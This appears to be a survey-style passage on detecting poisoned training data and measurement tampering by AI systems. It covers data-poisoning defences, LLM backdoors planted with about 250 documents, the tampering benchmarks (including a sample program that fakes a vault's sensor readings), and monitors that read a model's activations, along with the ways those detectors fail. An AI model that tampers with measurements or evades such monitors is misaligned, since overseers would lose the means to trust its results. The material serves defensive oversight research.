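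A − P = A − [(1 − π)A + πB] = π(A − B)

The two aims nearly cancel for ordinary examples, but only the second applies to poisoned ones. The poisoned examples therefore end up with a high loss, which serves as their anomaly score.

The factor π is an obstacle here, as it is in PU learning. Pan and colleagues report that when poisoned examples are rare, raising the loss outweighs the other aim, and ordinary examples also end up with a high loss. They solve this by nesting one such procedure inside another. The inner one selects the most suspicious examples, and the outer one raises the loss on only those. If the pool is 1% poisoned and the suspicious group is 50% poisoned, the factor rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

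Pan and colleagues report that ASSET was the only method that worked reliably in all 56 settings, and that it detected the clean-label attack the others missed. The tests included networks that first learn from unlabeled images and existing networks that a user trains further. But the cancellation works only for examples that the clean set represents. In the coding case, where the reviewers checked only easy runs, nothing would keep the loss low on long honest repairs.

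### One bad example in the clean set

An attacker may also get a planted example into the trusted set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how this affects several published defences.

| Defence and measure | Planted examples in the clean set | Result with a clean set | Result with planted examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency detector: poisoned examples caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
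| MNTD: AUROC for recognising backdoored networks | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |

The frequency detector presumably failed because it learned from the single planted example that the trigger is normal. The particle physicists' comparison of two mixtures tolerates such contamination much better, at least in theory.

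Careful reading doesn't guarantee a clean set either. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, though they still missed many. When the attacker had made only slight changes to the image and left the label correct, people did about as well as random selection. In the coding case, reviewers would probably notice a deleted test more easily than a planted run in which every line can be defended.

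Meta-Sift looks for a clean subset automatically. It assumes that poisoned data follows a different distribution from clean data, so a model trained on one predicts the other badly. It therefore looks for the split where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. Trying every split would take too long, so it uses weights that can place each example partly in both parts, and adjusts them gradually. To make the selection more reliable, it repeats this on slightly altered copies of the examples and combines the results.

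Zeng and colleagues report that the selected examples were all clean under a wide range of attacks. Selecting clean examples is easier than finding every poisoned one, because a defence may need a clean set of less than 1% of the data, and the method can leave out anything doubtful. But the examples that remain tend to be typical, which brings back trusted-pool shift.

### When most of the data may be corrupt

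Even the median fails once planted examples outnumber the rest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a learner can still do in this case. Suppose only 30% of the runs in a pool are genuine, with a mean of 0 on some feature. An attacker supplies the other 70% and arranges most of them in two groups that have the same size and shape as the genuine data but means of 10 and 20. Nothing in the pool then shows which of the three groups is genuine.

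There can be at most three such candidates, however, because each separate group needs 30% of the runs. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm therefore outputs a short list of answers, at least one of which should be close to the truth. In the semi-verified model, the learner also has a few verified examples from the genuine distribution. A single verified run with a value of 0.4 would be enough to choose 0 from the list of 0, 10 and 20.

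Choosing from a list takes far fewer verified examples than learning the answer from them alone. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the number of verified examples can be much smaller than the number of features. But earlier algorithms listed only rough answers, so the final answer was also rough. *A Data Prism* (2017) studies workers who each answer some of a large set of yes-or-no questions, when only a fraction of the workers are reliable. Its method does not need more verified answers as the number of questions grows.

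These results are less useful for finding individual planted examples. They recover a property of the genuine data as a whole, such as its mean, and an example close to that mean may still be poisoned. Trusted-pool shift is a risk here too, because it could make the verified examples match the wrong candidate best.

### A few hundred documents among millions

With language models, by contrast, the concern is usually a tiny number of planted documents in a huge pool. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase,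 so the number may be different for more complex behaviour.

If an attack's strength depends on the number of planted documents and not on their share, adding clean data makes the attack harder to detect without weakening it. For example, 250 planted documents in a pool of 10 million make up 0.0025% of it. At that share, the guarantee of Tran and colleagues would require a gap of about 490σ between planted and clean documents, compared with 11σ at a share of 5%. Even a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 10,000 clean documents along with at most 250 planted ones. The methods for estimating the anomaly share would almost certainly return zero.

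Filters have a better chance with smaller training sets. In the coding case, 250 planted runs would be 2.5% of the pool, which is within the range where filters have sometimes worked on images. However, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it tested on models of code had a 100% success rate, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

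A trusted set helps with rare planted documents only if it is very large. Suppose a developer finds a suspicious phrase in 250 of the 10 million documents. Even if the phrase were just as common in ordinary documents, there would be a 78% chance that a random trusted set of 10,000 didn't contain it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 120,000 trusted documents.

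## Do these methods separate tampering from real success?

Most of the experiments so far used anomalies that differ visibly from ordinary data, such as house numbers among photographs of animals. A tampered coding run that passes every test looks much more like an honest one. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four data sets to test whether a detector can tell tampering from real success without labeled examples of successful tampering. One technique they tried was comparing a trusted set with an untrusted pool.

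### Real and fake positives

Each example pairs a text describing a situation with several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. A hidden label records whether the outcome really occurred. All the measurements agree with this label in the trusted set, but some may disagree with it in the untrusted pool.

An example whose measurements all look good is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. When the outcome occurs, the measurements are almost always all good, so an example with even one bad measurement is almost certainly a failure, and only the positives are in doubt.

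A detector may learn from the texts, the measurements, and which examples are trusted. Roger and colleagues used the hidden labels to evaluate detectors and to train a reference detector, whose performance serves as a ceiling. They measured the AUROC for separating real from fake positives on held-out examples, with low scores now treated as suspicious.

### Four data sets

The table shows the training data. The last column is the anomaly share π for a detector that uses only untrusted positives, as a developer with a pool of passing runs would.

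| Data set | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives | Fake share of untrusted positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | about 420 | about 500 | 45% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | about 1,330 | about 110 | 9% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | about 11,360 | about 5,110 | 11% |

The diamond data turns Christiano's example of the vault into short Python programs. A vault starts with a diamond in it, then a "protector" and a "robber" each take a few actions. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". Here is a simplified fake positive:

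```
vault = [Diamond()]

# protector
vault.insert(0, HardRock())      # a rock as hard as a diamond
max_shine = lambda v: 5          # the shine reading is now always 5
str = lambda v: "[Diamond()]"    # the printed contents never change

# robber
vault.pop()                      # takes the last item, the diamond
```

The diamond is gone, but the rock passes the hardness check and the protector has faked the other two readings.

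Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for such actions. The trusted programs use only the easy templates, which never produce a fake positive. Half of the trusted programs keep the diamond and half lose it. Of the 20,000 untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives, 40% are real positives, 35% fail every check, and 15% pass only some checks. The researchers made eight versions of the data, each time leaving out a random quarter of the hard templates.

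The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories, in which an AI describes its plan for reaching a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank, and in the transaction records. The hidden label is GPT-4's judgment of whether the money would really be in the account. Trusted stories use simple language. In many untrusted ones, the AI earns real money by means that sound like tampering, such as hacking or forgery, so suspicious vocabulary alone does not reliably indicate tampering.

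The text-properties data is more contrived. Each example contains a text and a list of conditions, and each condition the text meets triggers changes to it. The detector must determine whether the text meets the last condition, which would add joy, confident predictions and a reference to a film. The measurements record whether the changed text has these three features. In a fake positive, other conditions have added similar features.

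Function correctness is the dataset closest to the coding case. A language model wrote most of the programs, the measurements are the results of five to ten tests, and a fake positive is a wrong program that passes them all. Trusted programs have at most four lines. But nobody alters the tests, so results on this dataset show how well a detector finds bugs that the tests miss, and they may not carry over to sabotaged tests.

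### Training a detector without labeled tampering

The simplest baseline trains a language model on the trusted set to predict whether all measurements are good. In that set, the measurements are all good exactly when the outcome occurred, so the rules "the diamond is in the vault" and "the readings will look good" fit the data equally well. But they disagree on every fake positive. The baseline works only if the model happens to learn the first rule, perhaps because it is easier to compute.

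Another baseline trains the model on all the data to predict the measurements. This teaches the model to classify fake positives as good, so it can separate them from real positives only if it is less confident about them.

The more advanced techniques start from a model trained to predict the measurements. Roger and colleagues hoped that such a model would compute whether the diamond is still there as a step towards predicting the measurements, so that its activations would contain this information. They took the activations from the position where the model predicts whether all measurements are good. The table shows what each technique then learns.

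| Technique | Examples used | What it learns to distinguish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted probe | Trusted examples | All measurements good, or not |
| Dirtiness probe | Trusted and untrusted positives | Trusted or untrusted |
| Evidence probe | Trusted examples, and untrusted ones with conflicting measurements | Agreement or conflict |
| Concept erasure | Trusted examples, with one direction removed from the activations | All measurements good, or not |
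| Exclusion fine-tuning | Everything except untrusted positives | All measurements good, or not |

The trusted probe has the same weakness as the trusted baseline. It may only recover the model's prediction of the measurements, which the activations are sure to contain.

The dirtiness probe is the classifier from PU learning, restricted to positives. It would rank examples as well as possible if the trusted positives were a random sample of real positives, but they are all easy examples, so the probe could learn to recognise hard templates instead of tampering. Real and fake untrusted positives both differ from the trusted data, but Roger and colleagues expected the fake ones to differ more. They also suspected that it matters where the activations are taken from, because activations at that position should mainly reflect what affects the measurements, rather than every difference between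 easy and hard programs.

The evidence probe learns from tampering that only partly worked. If a program keeps the shine reading high but not the hardness reading, the measurements conflict, and something has probably interfered with them. The probe learns to tell such programs from trusted ones, whose measurements always agree. The hope is that it also recognises tampering that kept all three readings high.

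### Removing the measured result from the activations

Concept erasure starts from the observation that real and fake positives have the same measured result, so a detector that relies on this result can't separate them. It removes the result from the activations as follows:

1. Average the model's activations over the untrusted positives, and separately over the other untrusted examples.
2. Subtract the second average from the first. Scale the difference to length 1 and call it u.
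3. Remove the part of each example's activations that lies along u:

new activations = activations − (activations · u) × u

4. Train a probe on the trusted examples' new activations to predict whether all measurements are good.

Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 if the readings look good and −1 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 otherwise. If 20% of the untrusted positives are fake, their average is (1, 0.6). The other untrusted examples are all at (−1, −1), so the difference between the averages is (2, 1.6). Removing this direction leaves only the component perpendicular to it.

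| Example | Activations | Position after erasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted or real positive | (1, 1) | 0.16 |
| Trusted failure | (−1, −1) | −0.16 |
| Fake positive | (1, −1) | −1.41 |

A probe trained on the trusted examples learns that higher values are better, and it gives the fake positives by far the lowest score.

The example also shows that the technique should struggle when few of the untrusted positives are fake. After erasure, the two kinds of trusted example are 0.31 apart. The distance would be 0.89 if half of the untrusted positives were fake, but only 0.07 if 5% were. With no fakes, u would contain as much of the diamond signal as of the readings, and erasing u would leave nothing to learn from.

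### Leaving out the doubtful labels

Exclusion fine-tuning continues to train the whole model. The model still learns to predict each individual measurement on all the data, but it learns to predict whether all the measurements are good only from trusted examples and from untrusted examples with at least one bad measurement. This excludes the fake positives, which have the only systematically wrong labels, so the combined measurement almost always matches the truth on the remaining examples.

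The rule "the readings will look good" would still fit the remaining data, so we need a reason to expect the model to drop it. Roger and colleagues imagine a model that makes its combined prediction in two ways, one based on whether the diamond is present and the other on separate clues that each reading has been faked. If training no longer rewards using the clues, the model may gradually stop using them. A model that arranges its computation differently might keep using both methods.

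Their own test casts doubt on this explanation. The predictions of individual measurements were supposed to preserve the separate clues, but training only the combined prediction gave an AUROC of 0.90 on the diamond data, compared with 0.89 for the full technique.

### Results on the four data sets

On the diamond data, the evidence probe, the dirtiness probe, concept erasure, and exclusion fine-tuning all beat the simple baselines. In one analysis, the evidence probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91.

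The paper is inconsistent about how good this is. According to its results section, no technique comes close to the ceiling set by a probe trained on the hidden labels, but its summary table lists four that do. Both descriptions are defensible. A probe that scores 0.93 is at most seven points below any ceiling, but it ranks 7% of pairs in the wrong order. If the ceiling were 0.99, for example, the probe that set it would make one seventh as many errors. The error rate is the more useful comparison for someone who has to act on individual alarms.

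The techniques did about as well on programs built from hard templates that the researchers had left out of training. Replacing Python keywords and other telling words with arbitrary letters also made little difference. This suggests that the model mostly learned patterns specific to this data and made little use of its earlier training on Python. Because a program assembled the data from templates, Roger and colleagues warn that success here may not carry over to more realistic data.

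On the stories, the three probing techniques designed for tampering beat the baselines, and the evidence probe did best. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. A probe with access to the hidden labels was almost perfect, so the activations contained the information needed to separate tampering from real success, but none of the techniques came close to matching that probe. Training only on trusted stories sometimes gave an AUROC well below 0.5. As with the easy and hard coding runs, some feature correlated with success in the trusted data must have been correlated with fake success in the pool.

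The evidence probe also clearly beat the baselines on text properties, although it stayed well below the ceiling. The dirtiness probe beat the baselines too, with only about 110 fake positives in its training data, which is encouraging for a method that depends on them.

On function correctness, no technique beat the simple baselines. The model was already bad at predicting the test results, with an AUROC of 0.80 for whether a program would pass all its tests, compared with 0.93 on the diamond data. Even a probe trained on the hidden labels did badly. A model can also predict test results by checking only the lines that each test uses, without working out whether the program is correct. In that case, its activations may not encode whether the program is correct.

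Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether these failures came from weak techniques or from data that lacks the structure of real tampering. For a developer, the result on function correctness is the most worrying because its programs and tests are the most realistic part of the benchmark.

### What failed tampering adds

PU learning has no labeled anomalies, but examples with conflicting measurements are a close substitute, and finding them doesn't require anyone to recognise tampering. The 3,000 untrusted programs with conflicting measurements in the diamond data play the same role as the few labeled anomalies in the earlier methods, except that they are failed attempts at tampering and the detector has to find successful ones.

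This also gives the evidence probe an advantage when real success looks unfamiliar. The trusted set and the pool were not enough to determine whether the 500 runs with calculated test values were honest. There would be reason to suspect those runs if similar calculations appeared in many runs where separate measurements conflicted. PU learning can't use this information because it treats every pool example alike.

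Two conditions have to hold. Conflicts must rarely arise from honest work, and failed attempts must resemble successful ones in the model's activations.

The first condition holds well on the diamond data and the stories, but not on the other two data sets. In the function correctness data, 45% of the untrusted programs pass some tests and fail others because they contain ordinary bugs. An evidence probe trained on them learns to recognise the kind of bugs that tests catch. The same would happen in the coding case if a developer treated every partly failed run as evidence of tampering. A run in which the model edited a test and still failed would be better evidence, although the model could have made even that edit honestly.

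The second condition failed when Roger and colleagues added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The evidence probe then stopped working. The note alone identified failed tampering, but it was the same for successful tampering and honest success, because the auditor finds nothing wrong in either case. The probe had learned to predict whether an overseer would notice tampering rather than whether tampering had taken place.

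Training a whole language model on the same comparison from the start worked much better, and some variants reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95. It probably did better because training to predict measurements had made the note especially prominent in the activations. The researchers call such a note unrealistic, but a capable model might well estimate its chance of being caught without one.

The researchers tried to improve the evidence probe by adding the untrusted positives to its examples of agreement, so that it would also learn from hard but honest programs. But these positives include the fake ones, so the examples were contaminated and the probe learned to treat fake positives as untampered. The change did not help in practice.

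Failed tampering attempts may also become scarce. If a developer penalises conflicting measurements during training, the model learns to avoid them, either by achieving the outcome or by faking every measurement. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to get more examples. People could write cases of partial tampering, which should be easier than inventing tampering that fools every measurement. A developer could also train a copy of the model with weaker penalties for conflicts and run it in an environment where tampering does little harm.

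These methods can also fail when someone other than the AI tries to tamper with the measurements. Suppose a thief tries to fake a camera image and the AI prevents it. The diamond is safe and every reading is correct, but the case may still contain many signs of attempted tampering. A detector that responds to those signs would penalise the AI for protecting the measurements.

### When the share of fakes is unknown

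Roger and colleagues varied the shares of real and fake positives in the diamond data. The evidence and dirtiness probes stayed accurate across the range. Concept erasure beat both when fakes were common relative to real positives, as the example with two activations would suggest. Because a user does not know these shares, Roger and colleagues recommend techniques that work throughout the range, or a combination such as the evidence probe with concept erasure.

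The evidence probe should be stable because its training data contains no untrusted positives, so the share of fakes can affect it only through the model that supplies the activations. The factor π still weakens the dirtiness probe's contrast as fakes become rarer. Even the text-properties data has a fake share of 9%, far above the 1% in many of the coding examples.

A user must also choose a threshold. Roger and colleagues did this without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores of the positives. They took the lower curve to represent fakes and the upper one real successes. They set the threshold so that 5% of the lower curve lay above it, which meant the detector should miss 5% of the fakes. The evidence probe actually missed 3.8% of them, and the dirtiness probe missed 3.5%.

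This is a good result for a threshold chosen without labels, but it doesn't measure false alarms. If real and fake scores have normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to means 2.09 standard deviations apart. A threshold that misses 5% of the fakes then flags about 33% of the real successes. About 42% of the alarms would be correct if 20% of the examples were fake, but fewer than 3% would be correct if 1% were fake.

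Fitting the curves would also be harder at 1%, because the lower curve would be a barely visible bump in the tail of the upper one. Roger and colleagues add that real data may contain several kinds of success and several kinds of tampering, each with its own cluster of scores. Two curves would then not be enough, and the lowest cluster might be an unusual kind of real success.

### What the benchmark leaves out

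The researchers constructed all the tampering themselves, so no AI system in these tests was trying to earn a reward or avoid detection. Roger and colleagues name this as a key limitation and propose tests in which a model learns from rewards that fall when a detector flags its actions. A model trained this way could learn tampering that the detector misses, even if the detector had a high AUROC on fixed data.

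They also call the tasks simple and artificial. For instance, the function-correctness texts include the tests, because the models could not predict the results well enough without them. A coding model in training may not see all the tests it will face.

Roger and colleagues made the diamond task easier by removing test programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one reading would have looked good even without the diamond. These programs made up half of the generated data and stayed in the training set. They combine real success with a faked or redundant measurement, much like a coding run that fixes the bug and also weakens a test. Because they were left out of the test set, the reported AUROC doesn't show how a detector would treat such programs. The researchers excluded them because a detector may acceptably pass or flag them, since either choice can remove the incentive to tamper.

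The hidden labels also played a small part in the choice of methods. The researchers tuned each technique without them, by how well it predicted measurements, but used them to decide which techniques to present in the main part of the paper. A developer facing a new kind of tampering could not select techniques this way.

### A later test with two competing classifiers

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, returned to the diamond data and the stories with a method that uses no measurements from the untrusted pool. ACE makes direct use of the fact that two rules fit the trusted data. It trains one classifier for each rule:

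1. Train two classifiers to predict the labels of the trusted examples.
2. Find the pool examples for which it is most probable that the first classifier predicts failure and the second success.
3. Train both classifiers to make these opposite predictions more confidently on a chosen share of the pool.
4. Choose the examples afresh for each batch, and raise the share gradually to its final value.

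On a fake positive, the classifier that learned "the diamond is in the vault" should predict failure, and the one that learned "the readings will look good" should predict success. The opposite disagreement should not occur, since the readings look good whenever the diamond is there. ACE therefore trains the classifiers to disagree in only one direction and uses the first as the tampering detector.

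Averaged over eight training runs, the evidence probe was still the best method on both data sets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories. Daniels and colleagues quote 0.95 and 0.86 from the original paper. ACE came within one point of the probe on the diamond data and did much better than the simple baselines on the stories.

The evidence probe's higher figures may not reflect progress, because the technique was the same. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the underlying models differed in their random starting points and in the order of the training data, and caution against direct comparison with the earlier results. If they are right, the detector's quality depends partly on chance. A developer without labels for the fake positives would not know whether a particular detector had an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.96.

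ACE also needs an assumption about the share of fakes. Daniels and colleagues trained the classifiers to disagree on 10% of the pool, which was about the actual share of fake positives. If 1% of the 10,000 unread coding runs were tampered with, the same setting would train the classifiers to disagree on 1,000 runs, at least 900 of them honest. Daniels and colleagues propose trying several values and keeping the highest one that does not substantially raise the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on synthetic images and a moderately strong one on real photographs, but they used the true answers to help decide how large a rise counted as substantial.

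The two classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant. Every untrusted example differs from the trusted ones in difficulty, so one classifier might learn to predict failure on hard examples in general. Daniels and colleagues mention this risk and suggest combining ACE with methods that make the activations of trusted and untrusted examples more similar.

Even so, ACE might be useful against a model that leaves no failed attempts for the evidence probe to learn from. ACE needs only trusted examples and a pool in which the two rules sometimes disagree.

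## Does unlabeled data help detectors that read a language model's activations?

The tests on the tampering benchmark do not isolate what a detector gains from an unlabeled pool. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported a more direct comparison in two research updates and a paper. The paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), compares detectors that had only trusted examples with detectors that also had the unlabeled data containing the anomalies.

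### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues trained two language models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that name a character, such as whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than 500,000 inhabitants. The models learned to answer correctly when the question names Alice, and to use a faulty rule that is right only some of the time when it names Bob. The researchers call such models "quirky". Other tasks included arithmetic, science questions, the hemisphere in which a city lies, the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another.

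An anomaly was any example in which the model answered for Bob. The trusted set contained only examples with Alice, drawn from the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test set contained examples with both characters, drawn from the hardest quarter. As in the coding case, the trusted examples were therefore easier than the ordinary test examples.

An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, and a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, possibly by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. The researchers therefore paired 16 names with correct answers and another 16 with the faulty rule. The trusted set used four names from the first group, and the test set used the other twelve along with twelve from the second group, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomaly. For a detector based on Mistral's activations, the extra names made detection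 harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

Detectors may still be able to rely on the names. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet their best detector separated the two groups perfectly on that task, presumably by recognising the kind of name. The same detector did nearly as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.926) as on those where they differ (0.964). A high AUROC in these tests therefore means that a detector can tell which character the model is answering for, but not necessarily that it can recognise faulty reasoning.

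### Online and offline detectors

"Online" detectors learn from the trusted set alone and evaluate each new example as it arrives. "Offline" detectors can also use the whole test set, but without labels showing which examples are anomalous. Johnston and colleagues compare the online setting to a high-stakes problem, where an overseer must catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs. The offline setting suits an overseer who can collect examples and improve the detector gradually.

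Most of the online detectors used the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples or the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares an example's local density with that of its neighbours. They applied these scores to activations or two other kinds of feature. Attribution features estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one part of the network were altered. Probe-shift features estimate how much such a change would increase the errors of a probe that predicts the model's answers.

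The researchers tried three offline methods:

- Quantum entropy scoring, as in SPECTRE, looks for directions with excess variance. Here the trusted examples supply the covariance for whitening, so the method does not have to estimate it from contaminated data. EleutherAI credits this version to Erik Jenner.
- The likelihood ratio method fits one normal distribution to the trusted set and another to the test set, and compares the two densities at each example. This is the comparison behind PU learning, with a simple model for each density.
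- The mixture method starts from the same two distributions, then alternately assigns the test examples to them and refits them.

The table shows average AUROC over the tasks.

| Detector | Uses the unlabeled test set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum entropy, activations | Yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio, activations | Yes | 0.828 | not reported |
| Mixture, activations | Yes | 0.778 | not reported |
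| LOF, probe shift | No | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| LOF, attribution | No | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| LOF, activations | No | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis, activations | No | 0.816 | 0.741 |

Two of the three offline methods did no better than the best online ones, so access to the pool was not enough by itself to improve detection. Part of quantum entropy scoring's lead also comes from combining scores from all layers, which the paper does not do for the other two offline methods. When layers are scored separately and the results are averaged over layers and nine tasks, the lead is less than six points, with quantum entropy scoring at 0.806, the likelihood ratio at 0.750 and LOF on activations at 0.749.

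The figure for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral is also uncertain. EleutherAI's first update gives 0.871 instead of 0.816. The higher figure combines the layers, which probably explains the difference, since the paper's detailed results contain no combined score for this detector. With layers combined for both methods, the gain from using the pool is 6.5 points, not 12.

### Where the gain came from

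The scores behind these averages differ widely between tasks. All scores in the next table combine the layers. The Mahalanobis results come from the first update and the others from the paper.

| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis (online) | Mistral, quantum entropy (offline) | Llama, LOF (online) | Llama, quantum entropy (offline) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
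| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | not reported | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| Whether a statement follows (NLI) | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
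| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |

On Mistral, the online detector had already solved six of the nine tasks, and the sentiment and NLI tasks account for about nine tenths of the average gain. On Llama, the gain on sentiment is as large as the total gain over all ten tasks, because the gains and losses on the other tasks roughly cancel.

Some of Llama's low scores arose because the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob on hemispheres, NLI and SciQ, which left little anomalous behaviour to detect. Without those three tasks, the averages are 0.904 for quantum entropy scoring and 0.843 for LOF. But Llama did learn Bob's rule for city populations, and both detectors scored close to chance there, although the same methods scored perfectly on that task with Mistral.

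The choice of features sometimes mattered more than the unlabeled data. On NLI with Mistral, LOF on attribution features reached 0.957 without unlabeled data, well above the 0.814 that quantum entropy scoring reached with activations. The first update also applied quantum entropy scoring to attribution features, where its best average was 0.840, slightly below the 0.852 of the best online detector using such features. With probe-shift features, the offline method was only slightly ahead, at 0.864 against 0.853.

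### When the answers flip

Nearly every detector failed on SciQ, probably because of an accidental difference between the trusted and test data. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy trusted examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test examples. Alice's answers in the test set were therefore almost the opposite of those in the trusted set, although her behaviour had not changed.

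The flip can even make Bob look like the normal character. If the correct answer to a test question is "false" and Bob's rule disagrees, he answers "true", which matches nearly all the trusted answers. On questions where the two characters disagree, the likelihood ratio method had an AUROC of 0.110 at the layer that the first update reports, so it ranked Alice as more anomalous than Bob about nine times out of ten. This is the same kind of reversal as in the example with easy and hard coding runs.

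Quantum entropy scoring reached 0.881 on those questions, but only 0.539 on questions where both characters give the same answer, so it handled the flip better but did not solve the task. A flip does not always ruin detection. The city population data had an equally extreme flip, with Alice's answers always "true" on the easy questions and never on the hard ones, yet two detectors scored 1.000 on Mistral. This is plausibly because the difference between the characters was much larger in Mistral's activations on that task.

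### Common anomalies of a single kind

The experiment favours methods that use a whole batch, because Bob has only one faulty strategy and his examples can reinforce each other. EleutherAI points out that the offline setting may offer no advantage if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples of them, since each anomaly could then be the only one of its kind.

Anomalies were also common in the test set. Johnston and colleagues note that SPECTRE was designed for rare anomalies and no trusted data, and that neither condition held in their experiment. Rarity matters because, as with planted examples, rarer anomalies add less variance, about 25 times less at an anomaly share of 1% than at 50%.

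Harmless differences don't shrink in the same way. When the researchers plotted Mistral's activations for the city population task at a middle layer, the direction of greatest variance separated Bob from Alice, and the second separated the easy trusted examples from the hard ordinary ones. With far fewer anomalies, the difficulty direction could become the stronger one, and quantum entropy scoring would then give it most of the weight. A developer looking for tampering in 1% of runs might end up flagging long, honest repairs instead.

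The offline detectors were also scored on the same test examples they had learned from. This is a fair test for filtering a fixed batch, such as the 10,000 unread runs, but it doesn't show how well the detector would do on the next batch.

The Llama result is also uncertain because the sources disagree about which data offline detectors had. EleutherAI's second update says they had easy examples of both normal and quirky behaviour, while the paper and the first update say they had the hard test data. If the second update is right about the Llama runs, the score of 0.791 measures how well a detector generalizes from easy anomalies to hard ones, which is a different question. The second update may be mistaken, since the other two accounts agree.

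### Why EleutherAI set the work aside

The second update ends with EleutherAI's decision to give this work lower priority. The team had held Llama out to test methods it had developed on Mistral, and all of them did badly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks. Llama followed Bob's rule less strongly than Mistral did, which explains some of the failures. But Llama's behaviour was still clearly quirky on some tasks where detection failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it.

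Changing the detector did not help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of LOF and 0.99 with that of a detector based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and the detector counted active features that had never been active in the trusted set. A normalising flow, which transforms activations into a simpler distribution, gave almost the same results as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

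What predicted success was how far apart the two characters lay in the activations:

separation = (distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob)² / total variance

No detector did well when this value was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, except on SciQ. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's. A developer cannot calculate this value in advance because doing so requires labeled anomalies.

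The team said it might return to the problem if it found a compelling and significantly new approach. In the paper, Johnston and colleagues still think anomaly detection could be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests. They had only two models, so they could not tell whether the gap between Llama and Mistral was part of a trend, and they suggest checking whether anomalies are generally harder to detect in models trained on more text.

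### Finding false statements in unlabeled answers

Detectors of false statements face a similar problem, since a deployed language model produces a large pool of answers, and nobody has checked which are true. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, use such a pool without a trusted set. Their method follows the same plan as SAL, which first picks likely outliers and then trains a classifier on them:

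1. Collect the model's answers to many questions and record its activations at the end of each answer. Subtract the average.
2. Find the k directions in which the activations vary most.
3. Score each answer by its squared distance from the average along these directions, giving more weight to directions with more variance.
4. Treat answers above a threshold as false and the rest as true.
5. Train a small classifier to separate the two groups, and use it on new answers.

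The first four steps resemble the spectral signatures method for detecting poisoned images. They work only if the activations for false answers lie further from the average than those for true answers, along the directions in which activations vary most.

Unlike EleutherAI's offline tests, the evaluation used questions that were not in the pool. The table shows AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model, alongside the best of ten results from other methods, such as asking the model how confident it is or checking whether its repeated answers agree.

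| Questions | HaloScope | Best other result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.786 | 0.680 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 0.764 | 0.747 |
| TyDi QA (reading comprehension) | 0.940 | 0.804 |

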